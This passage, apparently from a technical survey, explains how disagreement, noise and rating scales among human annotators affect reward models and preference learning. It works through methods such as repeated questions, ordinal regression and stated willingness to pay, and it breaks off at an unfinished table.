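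$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

produces the same share. A clear majority doesn't settle the matter either. If 70% choose the long answer, $\mu$ is 0.4, but $\tau$ could be anything from 0 to 0.84 and $\alpha$ anything from 0 to 0.6. More labels make the 70% more precise without narrowing these ranges.

It is generous to assume that people without a preference choose by coin toss. If they tended to pick whichever answer appeared first, the developer could not be sure of $\mu$ either.

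### Asking twice and allowing "no preference"

The developer can separate the three explanations by asking the same person the same question twice and by adding a "no preference" button.

| | Everyone is unsure | Two camps | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the long answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two people disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One person gives different answers when asked twice | 50% | 0% | 50% |
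| Share pressing "no preference" | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Repeated questions measure persistent disagreement exactly. If we count each choice as +1 or −1, the product of two choices is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ. The disagreement rate is therefore half of 1 minus the average product. For two different people the average product is $\mu^2$, and for one person asked twice it is the average of $m^2$, which equals $\mu^2 + \tau$. Subtracting one disagreement rate from the other gives

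$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

If two people disagree 40% of the time and the same person, asked twice, gives different answers 15% of the time, $\tau$ is 2 × (0.40 − 0.15) = 0.5. Here $\mu^2$ is 0.2, so about 72% of people choose the more popular answer. If nobody wavered, $\tau$ would be 0.8, so most of the disagreement is persistent. The remaining 0.3 could come from wavering or from missing preferences, and the developer can distinguish the two only with the "no preference" button.

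The formula assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given her tastes. If annotators remember their first answers and repeat them, a population that is entirely unsure will show no self-disagreement and look like two camps. Developers can reduce this risk by leaving time and other tasks between the two questions.

Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data built to match their model. A rule that used only 512 forced choices per question picked the right response little more often than chance. When the researchers added up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with a "no preference" option, they could reliably identify all three cases, but with either addition alone they confused two of them.

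Their mathematical guarantee requires far more data. When $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are each at least 0.2 from the dividing lines, classifying one question with 95% confidence takes about 15,300 forced choices, 3,800 repeated pairs and 240 answers with the button. A developer who needs only the average $\tau$ across a dataset can estimate it with much less data by averaging both disagreement rates over many questions.

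Even knowing $\tau$ exactly wouldn't show that people have different values. Two annotators may disagree every time because they read the instructions differently.

### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of real judgements. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and four annotators compared each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers excluded pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

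The researchers then read a sample of these disagreements and classified the causes. A pair could have several.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
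| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

Different causes of disagreement need different remedies. A setting for answer length could satisfy both groups in the necklace example. In another pair of answers, a user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer describes the server, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Annotators who disagree about this pair may want the same things from a chatbot and differ only in what they think the user meant, so the chatbot should ask the user which they meant.

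Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their examples make this plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they inferred the causes by reading the answers. When three of them classified the same pairs, they agreed only moderately. The datasets contain judgements from different people but no repeat judgements from the same person, so they can't show how many annotators would make the same choice again.

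Ordinary reward models hide these disagreements. Developers usually combine annotators' labels into one verdict before training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model this way on HelpSteer2 scores, it predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two answers when annotators agreed on which was better, and 1.22 points when they were divided. Reward models trained on every individual label still favored one answer too strongly when annotators were divided.

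### One reward model for many people

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what such a reward model learns. The paper uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, which instructions she followed and what mood she was in.

They describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when an answer covers the grant, and the other 20% gain 50. Covering the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2, but 80% of the comparisons favor the answer that omits it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

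Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to comparisons from people with different preferences ranks answers by Borda count, the voting rule that Zhao and colleagues applied to prompts. They also prove that no other algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. The reward model gets the order right if people's utilities vary around the average independently and in the same way for every answer. Advice about the Pell Grant doesn't meet this condition, because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most other advice.

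The Borda count gives less weight to extreme utilities. That hurts the low-income students, but it could also stop a small group with extreme and dangerous wishes from dominating.

Annotators can also manipulate a Borda count. Someone who wants answer A to win and sees B as its main rival can claim that a poor answer, C, is better than B. This lowers B's count and improves A's chances. A learner that receives only the comparisons cannot distinguish this lie from a sincere but unusual preference.

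To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested these models on Anthropic comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without including the instruction behind each choice. In one version, hidden context accounted for an estimated 47% of the variation in scores. The estimate was 11% when the researchers trained that version on the helpfulness data alone and 23% when they used only the harmlessness data.

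The ranges also made the reward model less vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. That figure fell to 13% when the researchers used a model with ranges and judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts fell only from 68% to 66%.

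Zhang and colleagues found that reward models of this kind, trained on every annotator's label, were also better at recognising pairs that people disagreed about. But a wide range of scores may also reflect random wavering, which Siththaranjan and colleagues count as hidden context too. The developer still has to repeat questions to find out whether people differ or are merely unsure.

### Patterns across several answers

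A developer might try to separate wavering from disagreement by looking at how people choose among several options. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) examines a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. No single set of utilities fits these figures. If KitKat has a higher utility than M&M's, and M&M's a higher utility than fruit snacks, people should choose KitKat over fruit snacks more than 84% of the time.

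One explanation is that people find it hard to compare chocolate with fruit. But the figures also fit a population in which nobody ever wavers:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

Some patterns rule out one of the explanations. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time, differences in taste alone can't explain the results. If everyone had fixed tastes, at most 10% of people would prefer B to A and at most 10% would prefer C to B, so at least 80% would prefer A to C. If instead A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, three equal groups with fixed tastes could produce the cycle, but a single person's utilities could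 not, however hard the comparisons were. Si found that differences in taste alone fitted the data better than hard comparisons did, for both the snack data and a second experiment on judging how similar images are.

Comparing more pairs doesn't always help distinguish disagreement from noise. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. Whenever one half chooses an answer 95% of the time, the other half chooses it 5% of the time, so the population splits 50–50 on every pair. The split is the same whether the tastes are strong, weak or absent.

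Letting each person choose the best of three answers breaks this symmetry. Suppose half the users value a short, a medium and a long answer at −1, 0 and 1, and the other half value them at 1, 0 and −1. The table below shows their choices if each person follows the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry model. The last row uses utilities of 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1.

| Population | Every pair | Choose short | Choose medium | Choose long |
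|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about length | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two camps with mild tastes | 50–50 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Two camps with strong tastes | 50–50 | 48% | 5% | 48% |

When tastes are strong, the medium answer is everyone's second choice, so few people pick it. Half the people choose medium over long when shown that pair, so the developer can rule out the explanation that everyone dislikes medium answers.

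Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that this works in general. If infinitely many people each choose once among three answers, their choices identify the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and accuracy, and that people differ only in the weights. The features must also vary enough, extreme weights must be rare enough, and the developer must not show different kinds of people different answers. Having each person compare many varied pairs would also work, but the number of pairs required grows with the number of features. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion when the noise follows a bell curve. In that model, choices among three are sufficient and necessary to recover the average utilities and how they vary together.

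In a simulation with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, Chidambaram and colleagues trained a group of language models on one choice per person, either between two options or among three. For each type, they took the model that suited it best and measured how often it agreed with that type's choices. For the two opposite types, agreement was 52% and 55% with choices between two options, and 58% for both with choices among three. For the third type, agreement was slightly higher with two options (65%) than with three (63%). Models trained with the types known, on much more data, reached 71% to 77%, so choices among three closed only part of the gap for the opposite types.

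One choice per person also can't show whether preferences last. If everyone preferred long answers on some days and short ones on others, their choices among three answers would look the same as those of two groups with fixed preferences. A developer deciding whether to store a user's preference for long answers would have to ask her again.

### How much average utility mixed preferences can cost

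Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the distortion that arises when people, rather than prompts, differ. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and she chooses according to her own Bradley–Terry model with consistency $c$. Each person makes one comparison, and the number of people is unlimited. The researchers prove that no method can then guarantee a distortion below

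$$\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-c}}{1-e^{-c}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is about 5 when $c$ is 10.

The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. Suppose 4.8% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 95.2% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. With $c$ = 10, the minority nearly always chooses A, and the majority chooses it about 47.5% of the time because its preference is weak. Overall, A wins half its comparisons, and so does every other answer. A's average utility is 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 of each other answer, but the learner cannot tell which answer is A.

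The training method also affects the loss. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a chatbot towards the von Neumann winner, which no alternative beats on average. Gölz and colleagues compared the worst case of Nash learning with those of RLHF and DPO. The figures below are approximations for large $c$.

| Method | Chatbot can change freely | Chatbot must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
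| RLHF and DPO | Between $c$ and $c^2/4$ | Can grow exponentially with $c$, or have no limit |
| Nash learning | $c/2$ | $c/2$ |
| Lower limit for any method, with one comparison per person | $c/2$ | $c/2$ |

RLHF does badly in the right-hand column because one reward model can't fit all the comparisons in a mixed population. Suppose most people love answer C and find A just acceptable, while a tiny minority loves B. If A and B are nearly always compared with C rather than with each other, B can win slightly more often than A, so the reward model scores B above A. This does no harm if the chatbot can give answer C. But if it almost never gave C before training and must stay close to its starting point, it has to choose between A and B, and it picks B, which hardly anyone wants. Nash learning compares A and B directly.

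These are worst cases, so they don't show that Nash learning would give users of an ordinary chatbot more utility. They also apply to public rankings such as Chatbot Arena, which fits one Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with different tastes and tasks. Its top-ranked chatbot may therefore not have the highest average utility.

Repeated questions can remove this limit. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies a learner that asks each person to compare the same two chatbots several times on the same task. The learner can then estimate each person's utility gap between the two chatbots and average those estimates instead of the raw choices. The number of repeats it must allow for depends on $\Delta$, the smallest difference in average utility between any two chatbots in the ranking.

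A simple method limits each person's estimated gap to the possible range, then averages the estimates. The number of repeats it needs grows at least as fast as $1/\Delta^2$, so making $\Delta$ ten times smaller multiplies the repeats by at least 100. The best methods need only about $\log(1/\Delta)$ repeats, so the same change adds a fixed number. One of them varies the number of repeats at random, and the average number per person and task doesn't grow as $\Delta$ shrinks.

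These results assume that the learner knows how consistent people are and that their repeated answers are independent. Existing data may not contain enough repeated answers. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three votes each, and a user's votes could be on different tasks.

Another option is to give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how to achieve Nash learning's limit for many groups at once. The method needs only one comparison per person and lets groups overlap, so a user might count as both a low-income student and a parent. The system learns one policy that chooses answers according to the user's groups. The amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse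 proportion to the size of the smallest group.

The guarantee improves when members of a group have similar tastes. If nearly all of them share a favourite answer, and the chatbot is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method by using people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. But the developer has to choose the groups in advance, and the system needs information about which ones a user belongs to. The admissions chatbot could use this method to tell low-income students about the Pell Grant only if it could identify those students.

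### What a finer scale reveals about a population

Forced choices and approval labels also hide how strongly a population is divided. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 60% of people approve of a policy on abortion and 60% approve of a policy on traffic. A finer scale might show most answers about abortion at the two ends and most answers about traffic near the middle.

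A finer scale can also make each person's answers more useful for predicting everyone else's. Kagrecha and colleagues asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. Everyone answered every question on an 11-point scale. The researchers then used the answers of up to 20 people to predict those of the other 19, and converted the scores to five-point and yes-or-no answers to see how much the scale mattered.

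They compared two ways of combining the answers. The first took the share of people who gave each score and moved it towards the typical pattern across all questions. The second used a neural network that could learn how each person's answers related to the group's. If a worker is usually harsh, a mildly negative score from her may mean most other people are positive. A plain average doesn't account for this, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't record how negative she was.

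With yes-or-no answers, the network needed about 17 people to match the average answer of 18. On a five-point scale it needed about 10, or 44% fewer than 18, and on an 11-point scale it needed 54% fewer. Training the network requires extra answers from a larger group, so the overall reduction is smaller. In the researchers' example of labelling 10,000 items on a five-point scale for a reward model, the total number of scores falls by 20%, from 200,000 to 160,000.

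The experiment measured how well the methods predicted other people's scores, and those scores can mislead in the same way as forced choices. Clusters at both ends of the scale may come from two groups with strong opposing views, from people who use extreme numbers for everything, or from people who would give a different number next week. The workers gave one score per question, so the spread of their scores combines lasting disagreement with noise.

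## Scores, graded comparisons and stated payments

Scores from different people are hard to combine because each person decides what the numbers mean. An approval label has one threshold, and a five-point scale has four, called *cut-points*. A score shows only that the rater's utility for an output lies between two of her cut-points. Suppose the strict cook and the lenient cook, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels the learner couldn't compare, now rate recipes from 1 to 5.

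| Score | Strict cook's utility | Lenient cook's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0 | Below −6 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | −6 to −3 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | −3 to 0 |
| 4 | 4 to 9 | 0 to 2 |
| 5 | Above 9 | Above 2 |

A 4 from the strict cook means the recipe is worth at least 4 to her, while a 4 from the lenient cook means it is worth at most 2. If a recipe is worth 1 to both, the strict cook gives it a 2 and the lenient cook gives it a 4.

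The steps on one person's scale can also differ in size. Suppose a restaurant changes three recipes. For the strict cook, the utility of two of them rises from −0.5 to 0.5, and the utility of the third falls from 12 to 6. The cook's scores for the first two rise from 1 to 2 and the score for the third falls from 5 to 4, so the total score goes up by 1 while the total utility goes down by 4. A learner that treats the steps as equal would recommend the new menu.

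### What repeated scores reveal

If a cook's scores vary from day to day, the learner can use the variation to locate her cut-points. With logistic noise,

$$P(\text{score} \le k) = \sigma(c_k - u)$$

where $u$ is the utility of the recipe and $c_k$ is the cut-point between scores $k$ and $k+1$. Unlimited repeated scores reveal how far $u$ lies from each cut-point. From these distances the learner can work out the differences in utility between recipes and the width of each band, so it no longer has to assume equal steps.

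As with thumbs, it still can't compare how strong different cooks' preferences are, because each cook's preferences are measured relative to her own noise. A cook who wavers more therefore appears to have weaker preferences.

More cut-points make large differences easier to measure. With a single threshold at 4, the strict cook gives a thumbs up to a recipe worth 9 about 99.3% of the time and to one worth 10 about 99.8%. On the five-point scale, she gives the first recipe a 5 in 50% of cases and the second in 73%, so the learner needs far fewer judgements to tell them apart.

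### Adjusting for each rater

Learners rarely have enough repeated scores to estimate every rater's cut-points, so a common shortcut is to fit a straight line for each rater. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) did this for 1,394 people who had scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 in the public PRISM dataset. A shared reward model first scores each answer. The method then gives each rater an offset for how high her scores are in general and a slope for how far she spreads them. It pulls both numbers towards the average rater's, especially if the rater has given few scores.

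With one line for all raters, the typical error in predicting a new score was 25.5 points. Using a separate line for each rater reduced it to 23.7, and pulling those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.3. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, and some of it remained even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information about the answers. So knowing whether a rater is generally harsh helps predict her scores, but it is little help in working out which answers she values.

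The method left the order of the answers unchanged for each rater, so the reward model still picked the better of two answers 68.3% of the time. Only a learner that uses the size of the scores can benefit. A linear adjustment also can't correct uneven steps like the strict cook's, and a high offset could mean either that a rater is lenient or that they are happier with the answers. The personal details that Raj tested, including age and education, could not replace a rater's own scores.

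### Graded comparisons and hand-set steps

Graded comparisons avoid part of this problem. A rater who says answer A is "much better" than B is judging both by the same standard, so her offset cancels out. But she still has cut-points, which determine how large a difference must be before she calls it "much better".

Developers often guess what these labels are worth. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three ways of adding the guesses to the Bradley–Terry formula:

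- A *margin* method asks the reward model for a larger gap when the preference is stronger. Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its Llama 2 model.
- A *scaled* method gives stronger preferences more weight in training, for example weights of 3, 2 and 1.
- A *soft-label* method treats each label as a choice share, such as 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest. Under Bradley–Terry, these shares correspond to utility gaps of 2.9 and 0.6.

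Guesses about how much weight each grade should get vary widely. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme in which "much better" gets a weight of 10, "better" gets 3 and "slightly better" gets 1. "Much better" counts ten times as much as "slightly better" there but only three times as much in another scheme, and neither ratio comes from the raters.

### Estimating the cut-points

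*Ordinal regression* estimates the cut-points from the labels. The method is old in statistics, and Afsharrad and colleagues applied it to reward models. They assume that a rater perceives the difference in utility between two answers, $s = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, plus some logistic noise, and that she picks the label whose band contains the result. The probability of a label whose band runs from $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ to $\zeta_{\text{high}}$ is

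$$\sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - s)$$

For example, suppose a scale has five labels, with cut-points at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. If the true difference is 1, the rater chooses "much better" 27% of the time, "slightly better" 35%, "about the same" 20%, "slightly worse" 13% and "much worse" 5%. The learner adjusts the reward model and the cut-points together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

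The bands can have different widths. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses the same model for a method in which people place more cards between two levels to show a stronger preference. Because the cut-points can take any values in increasing order, the model can fit someone for whom the third card means much more than the second.

The fitted rewards and cut-points can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the reward model places every training pair in the correct band, scaling up all the rewards and cut-points by the same factor always improves the fit. They add a penalty on large cut-points to stop this growth, so the size of the rewards depends on both the penalty and the raters.

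Afsharrad and colleagues compared the methods on two datasets with seven-level comparisons, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, using three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best version of ordinal regression assumed that the cut-points for "better" mirror those for "worse". The two benchmark columns below give averages over the six combinations of dataset and model. The last two columns show how well a Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 predicted the strength of new preferences.

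| Method | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Exact label | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Ordinal regression, mirrored | 63.8% | 78.5% | 29.7% | 72.5% |

Both benchmarks test only whether a reward model ranks the better answer higher. Mirrored ordinal regression had the best overall score in 7 of the 12 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, and one of the three hand-set methods had the best in 4, so the advantage of ordinal regression in ordering answers is small and unreliable. Its advantage in predicting the strength of a preference is much larger, even though the researchers fitted cut-points to the other three reward models after training. They tested these strength predictions on only 448 pairs.

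Learned cut-points also adjust to consistent errors in the labels. When the researchers shifted every training label by one level, the cut-points moved to compensate, so the average RewardBench score barely changed.

But the learner fits one set of cut-points for all the raters. If half of them say "much better" for any difference above 1 and the other half only for differences above 4, it fits a compromise that suits neither group. The top band also has no upper limit. A dangerous dose and a badly confused explanation may both be rated "much worse" than a good answer, and the label doesn't record which fault is more serious.

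### When noise varies between prompts

The logistic noise in ordinal regression has the same spread for every prompt, but people's judgments may vary more on medical questions than on spelling. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) points out that when the noise differs between prompts, forced choices reveal only the utility gap divided by the noise for that prompt. A large gap on a confusing prompt can therefore look like a small gap on a clear one.

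Whether known margins could separate the utility gaps from the noise depends on the margins' values. Suppose each comparison reveals the utility gap minus a known margin, all divided by the noise. Let the margins be 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C. Adding the first two results and subtracting the third cancels the utilities, because the gap from A to C is the sum of the other two gaps. This leaves (3 − 1 − 1)/noise, or 1/noise, which determines the noise. If the third margin were 2, everything would cancel and the noise would stay unknown.

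In practice, the margins are no better known than the noise. Khorasani and colleagues use equal steps by default, and most prompts in their data have only one pair of answers, which is never enough to determine the noise. They therefore fit a rough adjustment across prompts with similar features and don't claim that their method recovers the true noise.

### How badly calibrated scores can still reveal order

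Keeping only the order of each person's scores throws away useful information, even if nobody knows the raters' cut-points. Wang and Shah (2018) prove this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* for any distortion of the raters' scales, assuming only that each rater gives a higher score to an output she values more and that the raters agree about which output is better.

Their simplest case has two raters and two outputs. The developer assigns one output to each rater at random, so neither rater compares the two. A learner that uses only rankings therefore gets no information from the raters and can do no better than guess.

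Suppose the outputs are a good essay and a bad one. A lenient rater would give them 0.9 and 0.7, and a strict rater would give them 0.3 and 0.1.

| Assignment | Good essay's score | Bad essay's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater gets the good essay | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8, in favour of the good essay |
| Strict rater gets the good essay | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4, in favour of the bad essay |

Choosing the essay with the higher score is right in the first row and wrong in the second, so it is right half the time. But the gap is larger when the higher score is right. Wang and Shah's rule therefore trusts the higher score more when the gap is larger. It picks the higher-scoring essay with probability

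$$\frac{1 + w(\text{gap})}{2}$$

where $w$ is any function that rises with the gap and stays between 0 and 1, such as gap/(1 + gap). In the first row, the rule picks the good essay 72% of the time. In the second, it picks the good essay 36% of the time. On average it is right 54% of the time.

This works for any pair of raters. The lenient and strict raters each score the good essay higher than the bad one, so moving from the second row to the first always raises the good essay's score relative to the bad essay's. The random assignment makes both rows equally likely, so the rule gains more in one row than it loses in the other.

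Wang and Shah also prove that the random choice is necessary, since no fixed rule can beat guessing for every possible pair of raters. Taking the average or median over many raters doesn't solve the problem either, because each new rater may distort the scores in a new way. Wang and Shah's rule extends to many raters by pairing up the scores, applying the random choice to each pair and taking a majority vote. They also show that when each rater scores two of many items, a similar method beats every method based only on rankings, if every true order is equally likely beforehand.

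The rule with this guarantee is less accurate than always trusting the higher score when the raters are well calibrated. In a simulation with two perfectly calibrated raters, the rule made about 25% fewer errors than guessing, while always trusting the higher score would have made none. When one rater added 1 to every score, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, and trusting the higher score was no better than guessing.

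The gains are small, and the method recovers only the order of the items. Wang and Shah also had careful reviewing in mind, such as judging conference papers. They note that in quick online tasks, people's scores may contradict their own rankings, and that rankings are often faster to give. But their theorem refutes the common view that uncalibrated scores contain no information beyond a ranking. Developers also have a reason to assign outputs to raters at random, because the argument fails if a lenient rater always scores the same chatbot.

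### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that comparisons alone can't determine trade-offs between prompts, tried to measure directly how much better one answer was than another by asking about money. Their labellers saw two answers to a prompt, ranked them and typed in their *willingness to pay*, the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five dollars should then be worth five times as much as one dollar on every prompt, which isn't true of points on a rating scale.

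Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made more than 25,000 such judgements on prompts from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. They earned about $15 an hour and reported that adding an amount took 6–10% longer than only choosing an answer. In one example with a high value (6.34), the worse answer to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message. In another with a low value (0.13), both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and one was a little more formal.

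The learner trains its rewards to reproduce the payments. For each pair, it minimises

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

where $w$ is the payment for moving from answer $y$ to answer $y'$. Whitfill and Slocum also made a version of DPO that works this way, called cardinal DPO. They prove that with unlimited data and accurate payments, a learner that maximises the average of these rewards picks the best available model.

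The paper presents two pieces of evidence that the payments contain information that Bradley–Terry misses, but neither is strong. First, the payments cluster more tightly around zero than a logistic curve would predict. But the logistic curve in Bradley–Terry describes noise in choices about a given pair, not how gaps vary from one pair to the next. Second, cardinal DPO predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO, but only cardinal DPO had been trained on payments.

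#### Three experiments

The first experiment tested whether payments for individual answers add up to the right choice of model. Whitfill and Slocum built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to judge each model as a whole. The labeller compared the answers to each prompt, stated her payments, and then said which model she preferred overall. In 401 trials, cardinal DPO favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 trials, in which cardinal DPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. (Both were right if the labeller had no preference.)

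This is the most direct evidence that payments help with trade-offs. But the same person stated the payments and gave the final verdict, so the experiment measures whether her answers are consistent. She may also have reached the verdict by adding up her payments. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may overstate the result.

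The second experiment used a reward model in place of human raters. For cardinal DPO, each pair was labelled with the exact difference between the reward model's two scores, and for DPO, with only the winner. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each method and scored new answers with the simulated rater's utilities. Cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that stated payments would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many of them as winner-only labels. That inference assumes labels as precise as the reward model's, but people's stated payments are noisy.

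The third experiment used the real payments with the same training method.

| Test | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

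Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style. Cardinal DPO did better on the important pairs and worse on style, as the researchers intended. If the payments are right, the improvement on important pairs justifies losing some accuracy on style.

Judging by the absolute figures, neither method learned much about the labellers' preferences overall, since a coin toss would favour the preferred answer 50% of the time. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, cardinal DPO won 55% more often than DPO but still won fewer than 6 comparisons in 100. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for this experiment. The results also depended heavily on the penalty strength $\beta$. With a weaker penalty, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO 50%. With a stronger one, both did so only 34% of the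 time. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods differed by less than half a percentage point.

### What the payments assume

People in these experiments didn't actually pay the amounts they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics which found that people state roughly what they would really pay. If a labeller doubles every amount, the trade-offs stay the same, but they change if she exaggerates some amounts more than others. Suppose she would pay $1 to fix a clumsy sentence and $5 to correct a wrong dose, but states $1 and $20. The learner would then give up up to 19 better sentences for one correct dose, when she would give up only 4.

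The method also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person, however much she has already spent. This is reasonable for small improvements, but for serious errors her budget limits what she can offer. A labeller with $1,000 can't offer more than that to prevent a fatal overdose, even if she considers it a million times worse than a clumsy sentence. Stated payments therefore have a ceiling, as a five-point scale does, although it is far higher. The labeller also usually didn't ask the question herself, so it's unclear whether she should state what the answer is worth to her or to the person who did.

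A dollar is also worth more to a poor labeller than to a rich one. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for this by dividing each labeller's payments by the standard deviation of that labeller's payments, which gives every labeller the same spread. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves preferences over models unchanged. But their adjustment multiplies each labeller's utilities by a different number, which the theorem doesn't cover.

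Suppose one labeller judges mostly birthday poems, and her payments have a standard deviation of $1. Another judges mostly medical answers, and hers have a standard deviation of $50. After rescaling, a $1 improvement to a poem counts as much as a $50 improvement to a medical answer, so the learner again can't tell which matters more. Assigning prompts to labellers at random would largely prevent this, because they would all judge a similar mix of prompts.

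Developers could check the rescaling by having several labellers price the same pairs. Whitfill and Slocum's training data has no such overlap. In a small separate set, the labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

For some judgements, the labellers set the value of a reference improvement at 1 and expressed other improvements as multiples of it, instead of using money. Wealth does not affect this scale, but the scale is the same for everyone only if they all value the reference improvement equally. The published dataset combines these judgements with the monetary ones.

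### Whether to keep the grades

Meta's Llama 3 team asked annotators to choose among four strengths of preference, then treated the top two as identical and dropped comparisons rated at the lower two, according to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024). *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proves that discarding grades can be better when the goal is to rank items.

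Xu and colleagues analyse the *counting method*, which ranks items by the total points they receive across their comparisons. With graded comparisons, a slight win might add 1 point and a big win 3, while losses subtract the same amounts. With binary comparisons, every win adds 1 and every loss subtracts 1. They show that, given enough comparisons, the binary totals are more likely to produce the correct order, and that the ratio of binary errors to graded errors shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows.

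The reason is the *signal-to-noise ratio*, which is the squared average result divided by the variance of the results. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and half of each group call the difference slight while the other half call it big.

| | Binary | Graded, 1 or 3 points |
|---|---|---|
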